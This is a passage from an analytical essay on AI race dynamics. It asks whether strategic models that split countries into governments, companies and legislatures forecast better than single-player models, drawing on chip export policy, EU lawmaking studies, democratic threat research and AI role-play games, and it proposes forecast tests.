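A company can also affect an AI race by changing what its government wants. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. In December President Trump decided to allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, with 25 percent going to the government. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 for reviewing these sales case by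 case.

Nvidia had lobbied for the sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump shortly before both the July and December decisions. He argued that restrictions would encourage China to develop its own chips and make it less dependent on American technology.

If the United States is a single player, it should sell the chips only if the revenue and China's dependence are worth more to it than the computing power China gains. If Nvidia has separate goals, it should press for sales even when they hurt the country, because it receives most of the revenue and bears little of the strategic loss. Both explanations fit the decision to sell. The meetings make it more likely that lobbying mattered, but Trump may have agreed with Huang already or wanted better trade relations with China. Nvidia did not simply dictate policy, since it failed to prevent the restriction in April.

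The government's programme for promoting AI exports raises similar doubts. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme should serve the country's foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The two are hard to separate when a company's sales also advance the government's aims.

Selling chips to Chinese developers resembles subsidizing the less productive competitor in the model by Jensen and colleagues. If safety becomes much harder as performance rises, which they think is more likely, narrowing the gap between competitors encourages them to cut corners on safety. If safety is easy to maintain, the same sales could make the race safer, because a developer that is far behind has more reason to neglect safety.

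The chip trade also provides some evidence that Chinese companies' goals can differ from their government's. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The companies had been willing to buy it. A model with China as one player would leave out this disagreement, but would still predict China's purchases correctly if the companies obeyed.

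### American companies that use Chinese models

American companies are also adopting Chinese AI models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by The Record in November 2026, describes a study by the Republican chairs of two committees in the House of Representatives. The study's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. They called the trend a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

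If American companies shared a national goal of beating China, they would probably favour American models. Many instead chose models by price and quality, as companies with separate goals would. They were not disobeying the government, which had not banned Chinese models. The case shows that companies' goals differ from those of some senior politicians, but it does not show what companies would do if a ban became law.

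Their thousands of purchasing decisions could still change the United States' payoffs in its race with China, without any decision by the government. If American companies can use good Chinese models cheaply, the United States loses less by coming second, which lowers the first-mover advantage in the RAND model and makes restraint easier to sustain. If dependence on Chinese models makes the country less secure, coming second becomes worse and restraint becomes harder to sustain. The committee chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

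### Companies that sign when their government does not

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

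In a model where each country is one player, the American refusal would also apply to American companies. A model with separate companies allows some to sign and others to refuse, as happened. Analysts who looked only at the list of countries would conclude that the leading American developers had promised nothing.

However, the promises require little of the companies. The Paris Call provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and for sharing alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could sign it without slowing down, so the signatures are weak evidence that companies would accept a slowdown their government opposed.

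The Paris Call brings states and companies into one agreement, as Vaynman and Volpe proposed, but without the commercial penalties meant to make companies join and comply. Such penalties are harder to create without Washington, because the American government is a major customer for American AI. Washington could also force a company to choose between its promise and American law by restricting what the company may share with foreign testers, as it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June.

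## Whether models with more domestic actors predict better

After a government blocks an AI model or a company delays one, an analyst can usually explain the event using a strategic model with either one player per country or several. Comparing forecasts made beforehand is fairer. Both sides have reasons to welcome this, because Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions depends on accurate predictions, and domestic-politics theorists think predictions go wrong when a model omits legislatures and firms. But few such comparisons exist, and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who helped develop selectorate theory, called them "exceptionally rare in political science" in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (2004). The best-known ones concern military budgets, European laws and international disputes.

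### Why a better fit can give a worse forecast

Suppose a country spends 10, 12, 11, 14 and 13 billion dollars on AI in five successive years. A straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, comes within 1.2 billion of every figure. A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through all of them exactly. For the sixth year, the line forecasts spending of 14.4 billion and the curve forecasts minus 15 billion. The curve fits every accidental rise and fall as if it were part of a pattern, an error called overfitting.

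Each domestic actor adds at least two numbers to a model, one for its goal and one for its influence. If the analyst chooses these numbers to match past decisions, the larger model will fit those decisions at least as well as the smaller one, even if the actor had no real influence. A fair test therefore uses cases that the analyst did not use to build the model. A model can also be too simple. For example, a forecast that repeats the average of past figures every year would miss an upward trend.

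Overfitting is less of a danger if researchers measure an actor's goals and influence separately, for example through interviews, instead of inferring them from the past decisions used to fit the model. Adding actors can then make the model fit even those past decisions worse.

### Forecasts of American defence spending

Ostrom (1977), in *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models*, compared two models of annual American defence spending. In the arms-race model, a country's spending responds to its rival's. In the organisational-politics model, spending results from the budget process inside the government. Ostrom forecast American spending from 1954 to 1973 with both models and with a naive model, a rule of thumb with no theory of who decides or why. The three models' forecasts were indistinguishable.

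Defence budgets usually change slowly, so a forecast that next year will resemble this year is hard to beat. Twenty years of data from one country may also be too little to reveal a real difference in accuracy. Still, neither side's theory improved its predictions in this test.

Other research on the same budgets challenged structural theories. Marra's *A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process* (1984) reported that a growing number of studies had found that the United States did not react to Soviet military spending. One of the few exceptions was Ostrom's *A Reactive Linkage Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policymaking Process* (1978), which combined the arms-race and organisational explanations.

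Marra divided the American defence budget process into four decisions: the armed services' request, the president's recommendation, Congress's appropriation and the Defense Department's actual spending. In data for 1947 to 1980, the people making these decisions responded to Soviet behaviour as well as to domestic politics and the economy. If Marra is right, adding domestic actors helped reveal the international pressure that structural theorists emphasise. But modelling four decisions also gives more chances to find a connection by luck.

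Poor data on the rival made this harder. In *Defense budget interactions revisited*, Shishko (1977) used new CIA estimates of Soviet spending to re-estimate a model of the American, Soviet and Chinese defence budgets. Neither of the two statistical methods he tried gave results that could help the United States choose a strategy.

### European laws and the parliaments behind them

*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Thomson, Stokman, Achen and König, reports a much larger comparison. The researchers selected 66 proposed EU laws and interviewed more than 150 experts, mostly officials, about 162 disputed issues. For each issue, the experts placed the member governments, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100. Where possible, the researchers held the interviews before the final decision, so that the experts could not adjust the positions to fit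 the result.

Procedural models predict a law from the formal rules about who proposes, who can amend and who votes. A small example is the president and legislature who end up at 6 or 3 depending on who makes the proposal. The compromise model leaves out the order of moves. It predicts an average of all the actors' positions, weighting each by the actor's power multiplied by its interest, meaning how much it cares. Suppose a government with a power of 10 and an interest of 30 wants 0, and another with a power of 5 and an interest of 90 wants 100. Their weights are 300 and 450, so the model predicts 60.

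Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) report in *Evidence with insight*, the chapter on the book's findings, that the compromise model predicted best and the procedural models worst. Even a plain average of the positions often did better than models based on more theory.

This is good evidence for simpler models, but it is little help in deciding whether to treat a state as one player. The procedural models contained more rules, not more domestic actors. All the models treated each government as a single player, and domestic groups may already have shaped the positions that the experts reported. Including the Commission and the Parliament as actors alongside the governments also improved the forecasts.

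Compromise may also be easier to predict within the EU than between the US and China. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén attribute the result to a norm of unanimity, in which governments avoid outvoting one another because they expect to need each other's help later. The study also left out proposals that never reached a decision, whereas a model of an AI treaty has to predict whether there will be a treaty at all.

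Slapin (2014) suggested that errors in the data had made the procedural models look worse than they were. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) replied in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error* that his argument relied on an unrealistic assumption about how governments' preferences are distributed. In their simulations, if the EU had worked as the procedural model describes, that model would have predicted best even with large errors in the data. They still advised against discarding procedural models.

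The most direct test of adding domestic actors used the same 162 issues. In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010) started from a model that uses only the actors' positions and predicts the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over a fallback. One extension gave governments more weight if they faced a powerful committee in their national parliament whose members disagreed with them. A medium constraint from the committee doubled a government's weight, and a large one tripled it. Other extensions added voting power or how much each actor cared about the issue. The median position served as a naive benchmark.

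| Model | Average error, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Predictions within 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Median position | 27.2 | 39% |
| Positions only | 21.0 | 43% |
| Positions and national parliaments | 22.9 | 39% |
| Positions and voting power | 25.5 | 46% |
| Positions and how much each actor cares | 19.5 | 45% |

Adding national parliaments made the predictions worse on average. It helped in only one of the four types of decision the researchers compared, and only slightly, reducing the error from 16.3 to 16.1. Schneider, Finke and Bailer think the constraints on different governments mostly cancelled each other out. More detail about how much each actor cared did improve the predictions.

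The result may not carry over to the United States. European governments usually come from the parliamentary majority, so government and parliament often want similar things, while an American president can face a hostile Congress. The researchers also chose the double and triple weights themselves, and other weights might have predicted better.

Parliaments seem to matter more when they have to ratify a treaty. Koenig and Slapin (2004) studied the negotiations over the EU's Treaty of Amsterdam and found that countries with a hawkish parliament and moderate internal divisions tended to do best, while highly divided governments did badly. Domestic constraints may even have given countries more bargaining power than the right to move first. This supports Schelling's conjecture up to a point, and an AI treaty that needed the votes of 67 senators would resemble the Amsterdam talks more than everyday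 EU lawmaking. But the study explains who did well in a past negotiation, which is easier than forecasting the next one.

The EU comparison also tested Bueno de Mesquita's own forecasting model, the "challenge" model. In it, many actors decide whether to challenge one another, and the outcome depends on implicit threats as well as positions. In a small trial that he and Stokman published in 1994, it did as well as the compromise model or slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. On the 66 EU proposals, it did much worse than the compromise model and only a little better than the procedural models. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén attributed its earlier success to luck in a small sample.

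Bueno de Mesquita questioned whether the researchers had measured every variable as the competing theories define it. He also pointed out that some of the models assume a single encounter and others assume a continuing relationship. His model might do better on a race between the United States and China, where threats are more common than in EU lawmaking, but the EU results give no evidence of that.

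### Opposite predictions about democratic threats

Another way to compare theories is to find a case where their predictions differ. *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) does this for military threats. If elections mainly constrain leaders by making war politically risky, a country threatened by a democracy should doubt the threat and resist more often. If open debate and audience costs mainly inform rivals by making bluffs harder, the country should believe the threat and resist less often. If only the international situation matters, it should make no difference whether the threat comes from a democracy.

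Schultz tested these predictions on 1,654 disputes between 1816 and 1980, taking account of relative power, borders, alliances and the issue at stake. Outside the two world wars, countries were less likely to respond militarily when a democracy started the dispute. For two neighbouring minor powers in a dispute over policy, the predicted chance of a military response was 34 percent if a democracy started it and 43 percent if a non-democracy did. When he included disputes during those wars, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

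His statistical models classified 67 to 69 percent of the cases correctly, compared with 51 to 54 percent for always guessing the more common response. He built the models from these same cases, so the percentages don't show how well the models would forecast new disputes. Much of the improvement may also come from variables such as shared borders rather than from democracy.

Schultz cautions that democracies may simply pick targets that are likely to back down, although a partial check for this weakened the effect only modestly. Schultz also cautions that democratic institutions may both constrain leaders and inform rivals, with the influence on rivals being stronger.

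The finding is evidence against theories in which states differ only in power, but not against treating each state as a single player, because Schultz's own game has only two players. The game represents democracy by making either war or backing down worse for democratic states, and no voter or opposition party makes a move.

Later research has weakened the finding. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) re-examined the data sets that researchers usually use for this question, including the one Schultz used, and found that they contain few successful threats by democracies. Washington Monthly's *Are Threats More Credible When They Come From Democracies* (2012) quotes their conclusion that most of the democratic "victories" were not successful threats. A country that doesn't fight back hasn't necessarily given in to a threat, because it may never have received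 a demand it could meet.

Another study, described on a London School of Economics blog, looked at disputes from 1965 to 1999 and found that democracies make more credible threats only if they have both a strong opposition and widespread access to the media. If so, a modeller who adds an opposition party also has to consider whether foreigners and voters can hear what it says.

### Role-playing games about AI races

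The closest thing to a test with AI companies and governments as separate players is a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version with eight roles. Participants played the American and Chinese presidents, their defence ministers, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, they negotiated and then chose public and secret actions.

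*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports on 43 later games, run between September 2020 and July 2024. The three people who ran them identified twelve recurring patterns, some of which support treating companies as separate players. Companies usually raced each other, and they told governments they cared about safety while often neglecting it internally. Agreements to slow down generally required a government to intervene, by nationalising companies in China or forming partnerships with them in the United States.

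Other patterns look more like a contest between two countries. American and Chinese companies typically sided with their own governments. The losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, whereas the RAND model assumes that exactly one country gets there first.

These games are weak evidence about real races. The people who ran them also designed the game and wrote the study, and they decided what happened when players tried something the rules did not cover, such as nationalising a company. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on their memories and some reports to clients. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, so they may have had the same ideas about how a race would go.

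Avin and colleagues cite research from other fields in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Those researchers could check the predictions because they knew how the conflicts had ended. The AI study had no known outcomes to check against, and no comparison group in which each country played as one team. An organiser could randomly assign groups to play with either two national teams or separate companies, ask each group to forecast the coming year, and later check which forecasts were more accurate.

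### A test for models of AI races

No one seems to have tested a formal model of an international AI race against what governments and companies later did, whether the model has one player per country or more. Roussel and colleagues cited recent events to support their argument, but they did not forecast decisions and check the results.

Researchers could begin with AI model releases, because their dates are public. Suppose an American company releases a model that is clearly better than any other, increasing America's lead over China. In most strategic models with one player per country, a larger lead gives the United States no reason to hurry and may make it more cautious. But if companies choose separately, the other American companies have fallen behind and should speed up. The two approaches make opposite predictions about the same event, as in Schultz's test.

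The researchers would have to decide in advance how to measure speed and judge which company is ahead. They could measure how long the other companies take to release their next models and, where companies disclose it, how many weeks they spend on safety testing. An independent ranking could show which company is ahead. The naive forecast would be that each company keeps to its usual schedule.

If American companies cut their testing time after a domestic competitor pulls ahead, that would count against the single-player model, whereas cutting it only when a Chinese company catches up would count against the model with independent companies. If the naive forecast did best, the extra assumptions in both models would not have improved their predictions. The researchers would also have to allow for new chips or methods that let several companies release better AI models at about the same time.

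The small number of cases is a serious problem. In *Econometrics and Arms Races*, Rattinger warned that researchers needed to study how common statistical methods behave with small samples. If a model predicts 9 of 12 events correctly, the result may be luck, since someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 7 percent of the time. With 18 of 24 correct, that chance falls to about 1 percent.

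A second test could use government decisions. Before the new Congress meets in January 2027, modellers could publish probabilities for a list of events in 2027 and 2028, such as a law requiring safety tests, tighter limits on chip exports or an agreement with China. The single-player model would use only the American lead, the estimated danger and China's behaviour. The larger model would also use the goals and powers of the president, Congress and the main companies.

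A simple way to score the forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the single-player model gives a testing law a 30 percent chance of passing and the larger model gives it 80 percent. If the law passes, the single-player model scores 0.49 and the larger model scores 0.04. If it fails, they score 0.09 and 0.64. The naive benchmark would again be a forecast that policy will stay as it was the year before.

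The larger model would fail this test if its average score were no better than the single-player model's, because the added actors would have complicated it without making it more accurate. The single-player model would fail if policy changed with the balance of power in Washington, as the larger model had forecast, while the lead and the danger stayed much the same.

Both tests depend on how well researchers know what each actor wants. Junge and Koenig (2007) concluded that scholars of EU lawmaking should take more care to specify actors' preferences accurately. For American decisions, researchers could copy the EU study and interview officials and company staff before the outcome is known. Few people in Beijing could speak as freely. Researchers could still test whether dividing only the United States into several actors improves forecasts of American policy, but the results would not show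 whether China behaves as a single player.
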